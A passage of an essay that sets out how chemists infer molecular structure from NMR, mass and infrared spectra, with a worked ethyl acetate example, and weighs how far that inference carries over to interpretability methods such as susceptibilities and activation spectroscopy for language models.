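# Determining molecular structure from spectra as a model for interpreting AI systems, and where the comparison fails

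## How a spectrum reveals a structure, and what the comparison with neural networks claims

Structure determination means working out which atoms in a molecule are bonded to each other and how they are arranged in space. Chemists can't see the bonds of a compound in a flask, so they work from spectra. A spectrum records how strongly a sample responds to a probe, such as radio waves or infrared light, as the probe's frequency or another property varies. Chemists infer the structure from the positions, sizes and shapes of the peaks. For small molecules, this is routine enough that students do it as homework.

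Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field with a similar problem. Its researchers study neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, and try to find the mechanism behind a given behaviour, meaning the computation that produces it, described at a higher level than single numbers. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Some researchers now measure how a network responds to small changes, infer its mechanisms from the pattern of responses, and call this spectroscopy. The name implies that an inference which works on molecules should also work on networks. Judging that claim requires knowing why the inference works on molecules.

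### What the instruments record

Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy relies on atomic nuclei that behave like tiny magnets, including those of ordinary hydrogen, which are single protons, and carbon-13, a rare form of carbon. In a strong magnetic field, such a nucleus can line up with the field or against it, and it has slightly less energy when lined up with it. Radio waves of the right frequency flip nuclei from the lower energy state to the higher one, and the spectrometer detects the absorption. In a field of 4.7 tesla, according to NC State's *13.1 Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy*, hydrogen needs about 200 megahertz and carbon-13 about 50. The common forms of carbon and oxygen have no nuclear magnetism and give no signal. A proton NMR spectrum records only the hydrogens, so the chemist has to infer the rest of the molecule's structure.

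If all protons flipped at one frequency, the method would be of little use for structure. They do not, because the electrons around a nucleus set up small magnetic fields of their own, which shield it from part of the applied field. Hydrogens in different surroundings absorb at slightly different frequencies, and the chemical shift measures the difference. IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, defines it relative to a reference compound:

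δ = (ν_sample − ν_reference) / ν_reference

Here ν is a resonance frequency. The reference is usually tetramethylsilane (TMS), whose signal marks zero on the scale. The numerator is in hertz and the denominator in megahertz, so the ratio is in parts per million (ppm), as Harris (2008) notes in the IUPAC recommendations. Dividing by the reference frequency also makes the result independent of the instrument. In an example from JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, benzene's protons absorb 436 hertz above TMS in a 60-megahertz spectrometer and 2181 hertz above it in a 300-megahertz one, but the shift is 7.27 ppm in both.

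The area under each signal is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it. Many signals are also split into several closely spaced lines, because each hydrogen on a neighbouring carbon is a small magnet that either adds to the field at the nucleus or subtracts from it. With three such neighbours, there is one way for all three to add to the field, three ways for exactly two to add, three ways for only one and one way for none, so the signal splits into four lines with intensities 1:3:3:1, called a quartet. In general, n equivalent neighbours give n + 1 lines, so two neighbours give three lines (a triplet) and no neighbours give one (a singlet). Equivalent hydrogens, such as the three on a freely rotating methyl group (CH3), do not split one another.

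The gap between the lines is the coupling constant, J, in hertz. It is the same in both partners' signals, so a chemist can match a signal to its neighbour. *A guide to the identification of metabolites in NMR-based metabonomics/metabolomics experiments* (Dona, Kyriakides and colleagues, 2016) puts the limit of the n + 1 rule at a separation between the two signals of roughly ten times J. When the signals are closer than that, the intensities start to distort.

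Mass spectrometry measures a molecule's mass. In the common instrument that NC State's *12.1 Mass Spectrometry of Small Molecules* describes, a beam of electrons knocks one electron out of each molecule, leaving it with a positive charge. Most of the charged molecules then break up. A magnetic field bends the paths of the charged pieces by different amounts according to their ratio of mass to charge, and a detector counts them. The result is a spectrum in a looser sense than the others, a count of pieces sorted by mass. The peak from molecules that stayed intact gives the molecular weight, but it need not be the tallest. For propane, this peak is at mass 44 and is only about 30% as tall as the fragment peak at 29.

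A precise enough weight also narrows down the formula. The best of these instruments are accurate to about 0.0005 of an atomic mass unit, according to OpenStax's *12.2 Interpreting Mass Spectra*. C4H8O2 and C5H12O both weigh 88 to the nearest unit, but their exact masses are 88.052 and 88.089, so such an instrument can easily tell them apart.

Infrared spectroscopy records which frequencies of infrared light a compound absorbs, and these correspond to the ways its bonds stretch and bend. Certain groups of atoms absorb at nearly the same frequency in any molecule. For example, the carbon–oxygen double bond (a carbonyl group) in a simple ester gives a strong band near 1740 on chemists' wavenumber scale, which runs from about 4000 down to 400. The lower part of that range is crowded and hard to interpret peak by peak, so chemists use it as a fingerprint. According to OpenStax's *12.7 Interpreting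 Infrared Spectra*, two samples with identical infrared spectra are almost certainly the same compound.

### An unknown with the formula C4H8O2

Suppose the mass spectrum has given the formula C4H8O2. Dozens of structures, called isomers, share this formula because the same atoms can join in different ways. Four carbons joined by single bonds, with no rings, can carry at most 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 hydrogens, and oxygen atoms do not change that number. Each ring or double bond reduces the maximum by two. This compound has eight hydrogens, so the formula alone shows that it contains exactly one ring or one double bond.

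The spectrum comes from *Exercise plus Solution* on nmr.tips, a teaching exercise for which Rainer Haeßner measured the compound at 250.13 megahertz on a spectrometer at TU Munich. Its three groups of lines are a quartet at 4.14 ppm, a singlet at 2.07 ppm and a triplet at 1.27 ppm.

The areas of the three signals are 5.10, 7.65 and 7.67 in arbitrary units, which add up to 20.42. The molecule has eight hydrogens, so each accounts for about 2.55 units, and the signals come from two, three and three hydrogens respectively. The two three-hydrogen signals must be methyl groups.

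The splitting of each signal shows how many hydrogens are on the neighbouring atom. The methyl signal at 1.27 ppm is a triplet, so its neighbour has two hydrogens. The two-hydrogen signal at 4.14 ppm is a quartet, so its neighbour has three. Together they form an ethyl group, CH2CH3, and the line spacings confirm this. The quartet lines are at 1023.86, 1030.99, 1038.14 and 1045.29 hertz and the triplet lines are at 311.31, 318.48 and 325.60, so the average gap, J, is 7.14 hertz in both. The n + 1 rule is safe to use here because the two signals are about 716 hertz apart, a hundred times J. The other methyl signal, at 2.07 ppm, is a singlet, so the neighbouring atom has no hydrogens.

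Taking an ethyl group and a methyl group away from C4H8O2 leaves one carbon, two oxygens and the molecule's one ring or double bond. None of these atoms gives a signal in a proton spectrum. The exercise treats the ester group, –C(=O)–O–, as the only way to put them together. At least one other arrangement fits the formula, a three-membered ring of the carbon and both oxygens, but such compounds are reactive peroxides that no one expects to find in an ordinary bottle. The chemist therefore relies on knowledge of which molecules are likely to exist, as well as on the spectrum.

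The ester group has two different ends, so the methyl and ethyl groups can attach in two ways. If the ethyl group is on the oxygen, the compound is ethyl acetate, CH3–C(=O)–O–CH2CH3. If the methyl group is on the oxygen, it is methyl propanoate, CH3CH2–C(=O)–O–CH3. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish them, because both have a quartet, a singlet and a triplet with areas of 2:3:3, the same mass to any precision, and the same kind of carbonyl band in the infrared.

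The chemical shifts break it. Oxygen draws electrons towards itself, which strips shielding from hydrogens on the carbon attached to it and moves their signal to a higher shift. A methyl group next to a carbonyl normally appears at 2.1 to 2.3 ppm and one next to an oxygen at 3.3 to 4.0, by the ranges on Purdue University's *methyl acetate* page. The unknown's singlet, at 2.07, sits just under the first range and nowhere near the second. For methyl propanoate, measured values come from Brown, in *The 1H NMR spectrum of methyl propanoate CH3CH2COOCH3*:

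| Signal | Hydrogens | Unknown (ppm) | Methyl propanoate (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet (CH2 of the ethyl group) | 2 | 4.14 | 2.32 |
| Singlet (the lone CH3) | 3 | 2.07 | 3.67 |
| Triplet (CH3 of the ethyl group) | 3 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

The unknown is ethyl acetate. Its CH2 group is bonded to an oxygen, and its lone methyl group is bonded to the carbonyl. The same reasoning rules out the ring peroxide, whose CH2 group would have no oxygen directly attached. *Foundations of Molecular Structure Determination* (Duckett, Gilbert and Cockett, 2015) reaches ethyl acetate by the same steps from a spectrum with signals at 4.12, 2.05 and 1.25 ppm, each within 0.02 ppm of the Munich values.

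A chemist without a spectrum of methyl propanoate could still have decided between it and ethyl acetate by using Shoolery's rule. The rule estimates the shift of a CH2 group by adding a fixed amount for each of its two neighbours to a base value of 0.23 ppm. A methyl neighbour adds 0.47. The ester group adds 3.13 if it joins through its oxygen, as in ethyl acetate, and 1.55 if it joins through its carbon, as in methyl propanoate. The rule therefore predicts 3.83 ppm for ethyl acetate and 2.25 ppm for methyl propanoate. The measured shift is 4.14 ppm, so the first prediction is off by 0.31 ppm and the second by 1.89 ppm. An error of 0.31 ppm is large for an instrument that resolves hundredths, but the rule is accurate enough here because the candidates' shifts are far apart. An error of that size would be too large to distinguish the esters by their triplets, which differ by only 0.12 ppm.

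The other isomers are not hard to exclude either. An exercise in Pearson's *15. Analytical Techniques* gives characteristic signals for four C4H8O2 structures, two of which are the esters above. Of the other two, one has a one-hydrogen singlet at 8.0 ppm, which fits propyl formate, and the other has a broad signal at 11.5 ppm, which fits butanoic acid. The unknown's spectrum has neither signal.

### The parts of a network

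A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and each new input. Anyone who has a copy of the network can read all of these numbers exactly, which no chemist can do with a molecule. But interpretability researchers lack a good description of them in larger units.

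Researchers early on treated single neurons as the natural unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the field now uses features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can hold more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is active only rarely. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour.

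Researchers use several tools to find such things. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. (In spectroscopy, "probe" refers to the radiation.) A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation comes closer to showing whether the network does. The researcher replaces part of the network's internal signal, for instance with zeros or an average value, and sees what changes in the output.

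A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to reconstruct the activations of the first as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. Sharkey and colleagues report a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced some of the model's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to make it, unlike a chemist's list of elements, which is the same for every sample. Dictionaries made from general training text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries made from chat-formatted text had one.

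Researchers use these tools for what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. They break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Determining the ester's structure involved much the same stages, from identifying fragments to proposing an arrangement to comparing it with measured shifts.

Networks also have something like isomers. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would probably add the numbers and carry. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect. Both methods give the same sums, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which one it uses. A list of questions and correct answers cannot show this, just as the formula C4H8O2 cannot show which of the two esters a sample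 contains.

### The comparison as an argument

Chemists can get from a spectrum to a structure because several things are true of molecules and of chemistry as a discipline. Written out as premises, they are these:

1. The measurement depends lawfully on the structure. An oxygen atom next to a CH2 group raises its chemical shift, and chemists know why.
2. Chemists have measured known samples. The amounts in Shoolery's rule come from compounds whose structures were not in doubt, and large libraries of reference spectra rest on the same kind of work.
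3. Chemists can list the candidates and predict their spectra. Carbon normally forms four bonds, oxygen two and hydrogen one, so C4H8O2 has a finite list of isomers, and a rule or a computer can estimate the spectrum of each.
4. Different structures give different data. The CH2 signals of the two esters lie 1.82 ppm apart.
5. Assignments transfer between samples. A quartet near 4.1 ppm that belongs to an ethyl group on an ester oxygen in one bottle can be read the same way in the next.
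6. An independent route can confirm the answer. Boiling the ester with alkali and then adding acid gives ethanol and acetic acid if it was ethyl acetate, and methanol and propanoic acid if it was methyl propanoate.

The claim about networks is that these premises still hold, at least closely enough, when a mechanism replaces the structure and a measurement of the network's responses replaces the spectrum. If so, a researcher can expect to work out mechanisms from such measurements much as a chemist works out structures from spectra, and with comparable confidence.

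Even a skilled chemist could not recover the structure if the measurement did not depend lawfully on it, or if different structures gave the same data. Known samples and predicted spectra can partly substitute for each other. A chemist who finds the unknown in a library doesn't need to calculate its spectrum, and one who can calculate spectra accurately can manage without the library entry. Transfer makes the thousandth analysis less work than the first. Independent confirmation guards against an error that affects the interpretation of all the spectra, such as a wrong formula.

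Even in chemistry, all of the premises have exceptions, which chemists tolerate because they mostly know where to expect them. Chemical shifts depend on surroundings as well as structure. Dona and colleagues show that the signals of citric acid differ in position and width across urine samples from four mice, even with every sample held at the same acidity. The suspected cause is metal ions that bind to the citric acid and do not readily show up in the proton spectrum. For most compounds the effect is small, and shifts in a body fluid are usually within 0.03 ppm of those of the pure substance in water. Spectra are often very sensitive to structure. In aconitic acid, rearranging the groups around one double bond, without changing which atoms are bonded to each other, moves a signal by nearly 0.9 ppm. Yet two molecules that are mirror images of each other give identical spectra in an ordinary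 solvent.

For networks, the premise about lawful dependence requires a measurement that tracks the mechanism the researcher wants to identify and is not distorted by other factors. A network is arithmetic, so its weights, its input and the measurement procedure determine the result of any measurement. That is not enough to satisfy the premise, because two networks with quite different weights might run the same mechanism.

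Philosophers of science have long asked how much a comparison like this can prove, and the account that fits best here is Mary Hesse's in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Hesse's standard example is the theory that treats gas molecules as billiard balls. The molecules share some properties of the balls, such as motion and impact, and Hesse calls these the positive analogy. Properties the molecules lack, such as colour, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody yet knows whether the molecules share. These are the reason for having a model at all, since new predictions come from them.

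Such a prediction needs more than a long list of shared properties. According to Hesse, the shared properties must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the property being inferred, and the known differences must not affect anything essential to that connection. Hesse compares sound with light, matching echoes to reflections, loudness to brightness, and pitch to colour. Sound also needs air to travel through, and physicists once inferred that light needs a medium too, the ether. The resemblances were real, but reflection and colour do not depend on a medium, and physicists later abandoned the ether.

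Some of the most striking resemblances between spectroscopy and the study of neural networks therefore matter little. A network responds to small disturbances, and one can plot the responses as a row of peaks, but the same is true of a bridge or a stock market. The chemist's conclusion rests on the six premises, so what matters is whether they also hold for networks. Most of them are still part of the neutral analogy.

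By the same standard, many of the differences don't affect the inference, such as networks having no atoms and needing no magnet. Some differences even help the interpretability researcher, who can copy a network perfectly, repeat a measurement with the same result, and remove one component while leaving all the others unchanged. A chemist can't remove one oxygen atom from ethyl acetate, hold the rest of the molecule in place, and see which peak moves.

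## Measuring how a language model responds to small changes in its data

Spectroscopy can work on a neural network only if the measurement depends on the network's mechanism as regularly as a chemical shift depends on the neighbouring atoms. The most developed candidate for such a measurement is the susceptibility, from researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how training data shapes the inside of a network. A susceptibility is the calculated strength of one part of a language model's response if a small piece of the training data became slightly more common.

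Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, take the name "spectroscopy" from the study of vibrating molecules. A molecule can vibrate in patterns called normal modes, each with its own frequency. Light at a mode's frequency transfers energy to the molecule, while light at most other frequencies has little effect, so a line in the spectrum marks a frequency at which the molecule responds strongly. Nothing in a language model vibrates, so they use a method from the physics of magnets to infer structure from responses.

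### Reading a response from fluctuations

A warm material fluctuates among many configurations. The probability of a configuration with energy H is proportional to exp(−βH), where β is the inverse temperature, so configurations with low energy are more likely, especially in the cold. Suppose a weak field of strength h lowers the energy of each configuration by hF, where F is some property of the configuration. The average of any other property φ then shifts a little. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem gives the rate of this shift as h grows from zero:

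d⟨φ⟩/dh = β Cov[φ, F]

The angle brackets mean an average. Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The theorem works because the field makes configurations with a high F more likely, so if φ also tends to be high in those configurations, the average of φ rises. A physicist can calculate the covariance from the undisturbed material, and so predict the response to a field without applying one.

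Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning in Practice* that this equation is properly called the static fluctuation–response relation, and that people use the better-known name loosely. The distinction matters here because an infrared spectrum records the response to a field oscillating at many frequencies, while this equation describes the response to a constant field. The equation's closest laboratory counterpart is a material's magnetic susceptibility, which is a single number rather than a spectrum.

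Even so, such numbers can reveal hidden structure, as *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) shows with a simulated magnet. The magnet is an Ising model on a 20-by-20 square grid whose opposite edges join up. Each site holds a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Elliott and Murfet emptied the middle column except for a single site, which made a wall with a small gap. They then chose one spin in the left half as a probe, drew 20,000 configurations at each of a range of temperatures, and computed the covariance between the probe and the total spin of each half.

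When the magnet is hot, with β below about 0.2, the spins are nearly independent and both covariances are small. As it cools, the probe's influence spreads through the left half but rarely gets past the wall. At a β of about 0.35, the covariance with the left half is more than 25 times the covariance with the right, so we can tell which side the probe is on from the covariances alone. Near the magnet's critical point, at β = 0.44, correlations stretch across the whole grid and get through the gap, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the wall becomes hard to detect.

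In a second experiment they closed off the edges of the grid and built a solid wall between the top right (region B) and the bottom right (region C). The left half (region A) stayed open to both. With two probes in each region and β at 0.44, the covariances were roughly these:

| Probe | With region A | With region B | With region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, upper half | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| In A, lower half | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
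| In B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| In C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

One can infer the layout from the table because B and C do not affect each other directly, both connect to A, and the two probes in A differ according to which of the other regions is closer. In this system the measurement clearly depends on the structure, but it also depends on the temperature. At β = 0.44, the data barely showed the wall with the gap. Elliott and Murfet could tell a good temperature from a bad one because they had built the walls themselves. Researchers who measure an unfamiliar network have to choose similar settings without a known structure to check the results against.

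### The susceptibility of an attention head

A language model takes a context x as input, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each possible next token y, where w stands for all the model's weights. The loss on a pair xy is ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x, w), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually follows. L(w) is the average loss over the training data. In the analogy with physics, the weights correspond to the spins, the loss to the energy, and a change in the data to the field.

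Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the method and usually apply it to attention heads, the components of a model that move information from one position in the text to another. For a head C, they define

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

where w* is the set of trained weights and u is the part of w that lies outside the head. The delta function δ holds everything outside the head at its trained value u*. So φ_C is the amount by which the average loss rises when only the head's own weights move.

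Now let a fraction h of the data consist of the single pair xy. The average loss becomes (1 − h)L + hℓ_xy, which is L + h(ℓ_xy − L). The average of φ_C over nearby weights is

⟨φ_C⟩ = ∫ φ_C exp(−nβ[L + h(ℓ_xy − L)]) dw / ∫ exp(−nβ[L + h(ℓ_xy − L)]) dw

with an extra factor in both integrals that keeps w near w*. The number n is the sample size, and the product nβ sets how strongly the average favours weights with a low loss. Differentiating the top integral with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβ(ℓ_xy − L), which contributes −nβ⟨φ_C (ℓ_xy − L)⟩. Differentiating the bottom one contributes +nβ⟨φ_C⟩⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩. Together they make −nβ times a covariance, and dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

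χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

An invented example shows how to read the sign of χ. Suppose three nearby versions of a head raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and that ℓ_xy − L is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the same versions. The two quantities rise together, with a covariance of about 0.0013, so χ is about −0.0013. Damage to this head hurts the prediction of y more than it hurts the average prediction, which suggests that the head helps predict y. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive χ suggests that the head works against y, which they call "suppression".

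Researchers estimate the covariance from samples of the weights, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). Here L_n is the loss on a finite set of text, and γ controls how strongly the samples are kept near the trained weights w*. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeatedly moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and adds random noise. It must run separately for each component because all the other weights must stay fixed. For Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to 3 and γ to 300 and used four sampling runs with 100 draws, taking 55 steps between draws.

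The sampled weights may not be close to the trained ones. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested the same kind of sampler on Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the tether was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the tether and not the loss. The same may not hold for Pythia-14M, because Ji and colleagues were estimating a related but different quantity on a model about 70 times larger. If it does, the average includes networks that no longer behave like the one under study, as if the radio waves in an NMR spectrometer rearranged the molecule. Baker and colleagues say that the quality of the sampling is their method's main limitation and that the effect of the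 sampler's settings remains poorly understood.

### Patterns in text as the counterpart of vibrations

Gordon and colleagues compare a single pair of context and token to a light source of mixed frequencies, which excites several vibrations at once. To separate the contributions, they use a counterpart of normal modes: patterns in the data that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. The true probabilities q(y|x) form a matrix with a column for each context and a row for each next token. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of modes, each of which pairs a weighting of contexts with a weighting of next tokens.

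Their smallest example has three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. One always continues with a capitalised word, one always continues with a new line, and one is ambiguous. If the ambiguous context goes either way half the time, the matrix is:

| Next token | Capital context | New-line context | Ambiguous context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| New line | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

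When each context is weighted by how common it is, the decomposition gives two modes. The stronger mode, with a singular value of 1/√2, gives equal weight to all three contexts and to both continuations, so it expresses only that a full stop leads to one or the other. The weaker mode, with a singular value of 1/√3, separates capitalised words from new lines. Its weights are +1 for the capital context, −1 for the new-line context and 0 for the ambiguous context, which does not help separate the two continuations.

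Gordon and colleagues prove that the susceptibilities of a pair, collected over all the measured components into a vector, break up along these modes:

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄

The sum runs over pairs of modes α and β. The coefficients s_αβ(xy), called propensities, express how far each mode accounts for y following x, and they depend only on the data. The vectors χ_αβ are the model's responses to the modes, and they do not depend on x or y. The last term, χ̄, is a constant that makes the average zero. If two pairs xy have similar propensities, their susceptibilities must also be similar. If a model has no response to some mode, two pairs xy that differ only in that mode have the same susceptibilities.

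The proposed counterpart of a spectral line is a cluster of pairs with similar susceptibilities. A cluster should form when many pairs share a strong mode and the model responds strongly to that mode. The proof is sound, but this prediction is hard to test on real text because calculating the modes requires the full distribution q(y|x), which nobody has. Researchers therefore find a cluster first and infer a mode from it. Chemists could use Shoolery's rule to predict a shift for each ester and check it against the measured shift, but researchers have no predicted number to check a cluster against.

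### Experiments on small models

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. They computed the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of their sources of text, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The first component accounts for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other. All the heads respond alike in this component, which mostly separates the beginnings of words from the ends.

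The second component is much smaller, at 1.83% and 0.39%, and concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Prior Art" has occurred earlier in a patent and "Prior" comes up again, an induction circuit raises the probability of "Art". Earlier work on the same model had traced this ability to five heads. Those five have positive weights in the second component, and the other eleven have negative weights. The circuit showed up the same way in all four copies of the model that the researchers trained from different random starts. Because another method had already identified the five heads, this is good evidence that susceptibilities depend on mechanism. A third component matches earlier findings less closely, since ablations had linked only three of its five positively weighted heads to matching brackets.

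For individual tokens, though, susceptibilities hardly correlate with the change in loss from ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide new information. It also means that susceptibilities agree with ablation on how the heads group together, but not on what each head contributes to a given prediction.

Gordon and colleagues moved to Pythia-14M and many more patterns. They drew 60,000 pairs of context and token from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text and code, or 780,000 in total. Each pair became a point with 32 coordinates, one for each model component they measured. They linked every point to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for clusters with low conductance, meaning that only a small share of a cluster's links lead out of it. They found 510 such clusters.

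Many clusters group tokens by what each token does, not by which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks italics. An opening bracket after a function name, as in f(x), is separate from one that introduces an option in a list, as in (a). Different tokens can also share a cluster, as the letters h, u, y, o and w do when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Other clusters form chains that follow the code of web pages, from the bracket that opens a tag through its name and attributes to the closing tag.

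Gordon and colleagues repeated the measurement on five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. They kept the clusters found in Pythia-14M and recomputed the links between points from each larger model's susceptibilities. In every model, the clusters' conductance stayed well below 1, the approximate value for a random group, so their points were still more closely linked than those in a random group. But new searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The researchers suggest that sampling gets harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more coordinates, and that models which respond to more modes have more diffuse clusters. The method resolves less structure in more capable models, and researchers will need to solve that problem before anyone can use it on a current system.

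*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies networks trained on simulated physics, where the change in the data has a definite meaning. One network, with 15 million weights, learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. A parameter h sets how densely the grids are filled. A site is critical if, given the part of the grid the network has already received, leaving it empty would break the path. The critical sites' contribution to the susceptibility was positive at every density, which Hitchcock and colleagues took to mean that sparse grids make paths easier to learn. As they had predicted, the network learned faster when they retrained it with a bias towards sparse grids, and slower with a bias towards dense ones. Simpler quantities, such as the loss and the size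 of its gradient, did not predict this as cleanly.

The other network learned to predict the motion of particles in a box. The researchers changed its data to give more weight to states with strong collisions. The susceptibility of the attention heads, which pass information between particles, was positive early in training and turned negative just as the error on colliding particles dropped. When the researchers let the weights of the whole network vary, the susceptibility stayed flat, so the change in sign depended on restricting the variation to the attention heads. The result links the ability to predict collisions to the attention heads as a group, at a certain point in training, but does not show how they compute a collision. Hitchcock and colleagues also did not study systematically how their results depend on the sampler's settings.

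### Activation spectroscopy

The word "spectroscopy" has another use in interpretability that shares little with this one. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, analyse a network's activations with a version of the Fourier transform. They record each neuron in a layer as on (+1) or off (−1) and treat the rest of the network, up to one output, as a function f of these values. Any such function has exactly one expansion of the form

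f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x^S

where S runs over all sets of neurons and x^S is the product of the values in the set. A large coefficient f̂(S) means that the joint state of those neurons matters to the output. With n neurons there are 2^n sets, far too many to check, so the method discards whole families of sets whose combined weight is too small. It also skips sets that merely duplicate simpler ones.

Reing and colleagues began with a function of four inputs whose coefficients they could calculate. It has 16 coefficients, one for each set of inputs. One pair of inputs has a coefficient of size 5/8, three other pairs have 3/8, and the remaining twelve sets have 1/8. Their method recovered the importance of each input exactly from the largest coefficients. Eight standard methods, tested on a network built by hand to compute the function, were off by 0.08 to 0.19 on a scale where 0 is perfect. When the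 researchers added 96 inputs of pure noise, their method was off by 0.04 with 1,000 samples and by 0.19 with 50.

Another experiment used a language model that classifies emotions in sentences. Intervening on the sets of neurons the method picked out changed the classification of 32.4% of the 6,400 test sentences. For one sentence, changing neuron 700 altered the result, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not, because the effects cancelled. Ablating single neurons would have given the wrong impression. The 32.4% is hard to judge without the rate for randomly chosen sets of neurons.

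This is a spectrum in the mathematical sense, a list of the parts that add up to a function. The researchers change neither the data nor the weights. Unlike the cluster research, though, the work includes a test on cases where the researchers knew the correct spectrum in advance.

### Whether the clusters describe the model or its text

Gordon and colleagues used 780,000 probes, all of them pieces of text, and in their formula each susceptibility is a product of patterns in the text and responses in the model. A linguist could list regularities such as closing quotation marks, months of the year and prepositions after passive verbs without using a model. The clusters might therefore describe the Pile and reveal little about what happens inside Pythia-14M.

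Gordon and colleagues partially answer this with a control experiment. They replaced the sampled weights with random noise around the trained weights, so the loss no longer influenced which weights were chosen. With the same text, the search found only 288 clusters. These were smaller on average, and each contained a narrower range of tokens. The separation between opening and closing quotation marks disappeared. The way the loss changes around the trained weights therefore contributes something the text alone does not. But the search still found more than half as many clusters with noise as with the sampled weights, and the noisy version still used the trained model, so we can't tell from this control how many clusters the text would produce by itself.

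The clusters persist in larger models, but this does not settle whether they come from a shared mechanism, because we would also expect them to persist if they came from the text. Gordon and colleagues conclude from this persistence that the clusters reflect structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to, which is a claim about the text and the models' responses rather than a shared mechanism.

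Intervening on the data gives a better reply. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use susceptibilities to choose how to change the data. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the responses by dμ = χ dh. The pseudo-inverse of χ then gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ. In the 3-million-weight model, Wang and Murfet gave more weight to the tokens associated with induction in the second component, and the induction circuit formed earlier. When they gave those tokens less weight, it formed later or not at all. A sceptic can reply that more training on repeated sequences would speed up a circuit for repeated sequences whatever the susceptibilities measure.

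In their other experiment, which is stronger evidence, small transformers had to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms scored perfectly on the training data. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that affect the two algorithms differently, and changed the data accordingly. After retraining, the share of networks that learned each algorithm shifted. Here the susceptibilities carried information about which algorithm the data favours, even though both fitted the original data equally well.

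At a larger scale the evidence is more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, a network that scores answers so that developers can use the scores to train chatbots. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% on cases where style favours the wrong answer, and lowered it by 14 points on cases where style favours the right one. The same data weights also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly on a model from another company. Wang and colleagues infer that the data weights reveal something about the data itself. That makes them useful for training better models, but a measurement that applies equally well to several networks is weak evidence about the inside of any one of them.

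Baker and colleagues would resist the distinction between responses and structure, since they borrow a definition from physics in which internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in a system's responses. *Embryology of a Language Model (2025)*, which extends the same work, more modestly treats the method as a complement to the search for circuits. Susceptibilities can point to something interesting, and researchers can then use other tools to work out how it functions. This description seems fairer. A cluster of closing web tags shows that the model's components respond to these tags in a similar way, but it doesn't show which component finds the opening tag or how the tag's name gets from there to the closing tag. An explanation of the mechanism would have to include both.

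### Agreement with sparse autoencoders, and the labels

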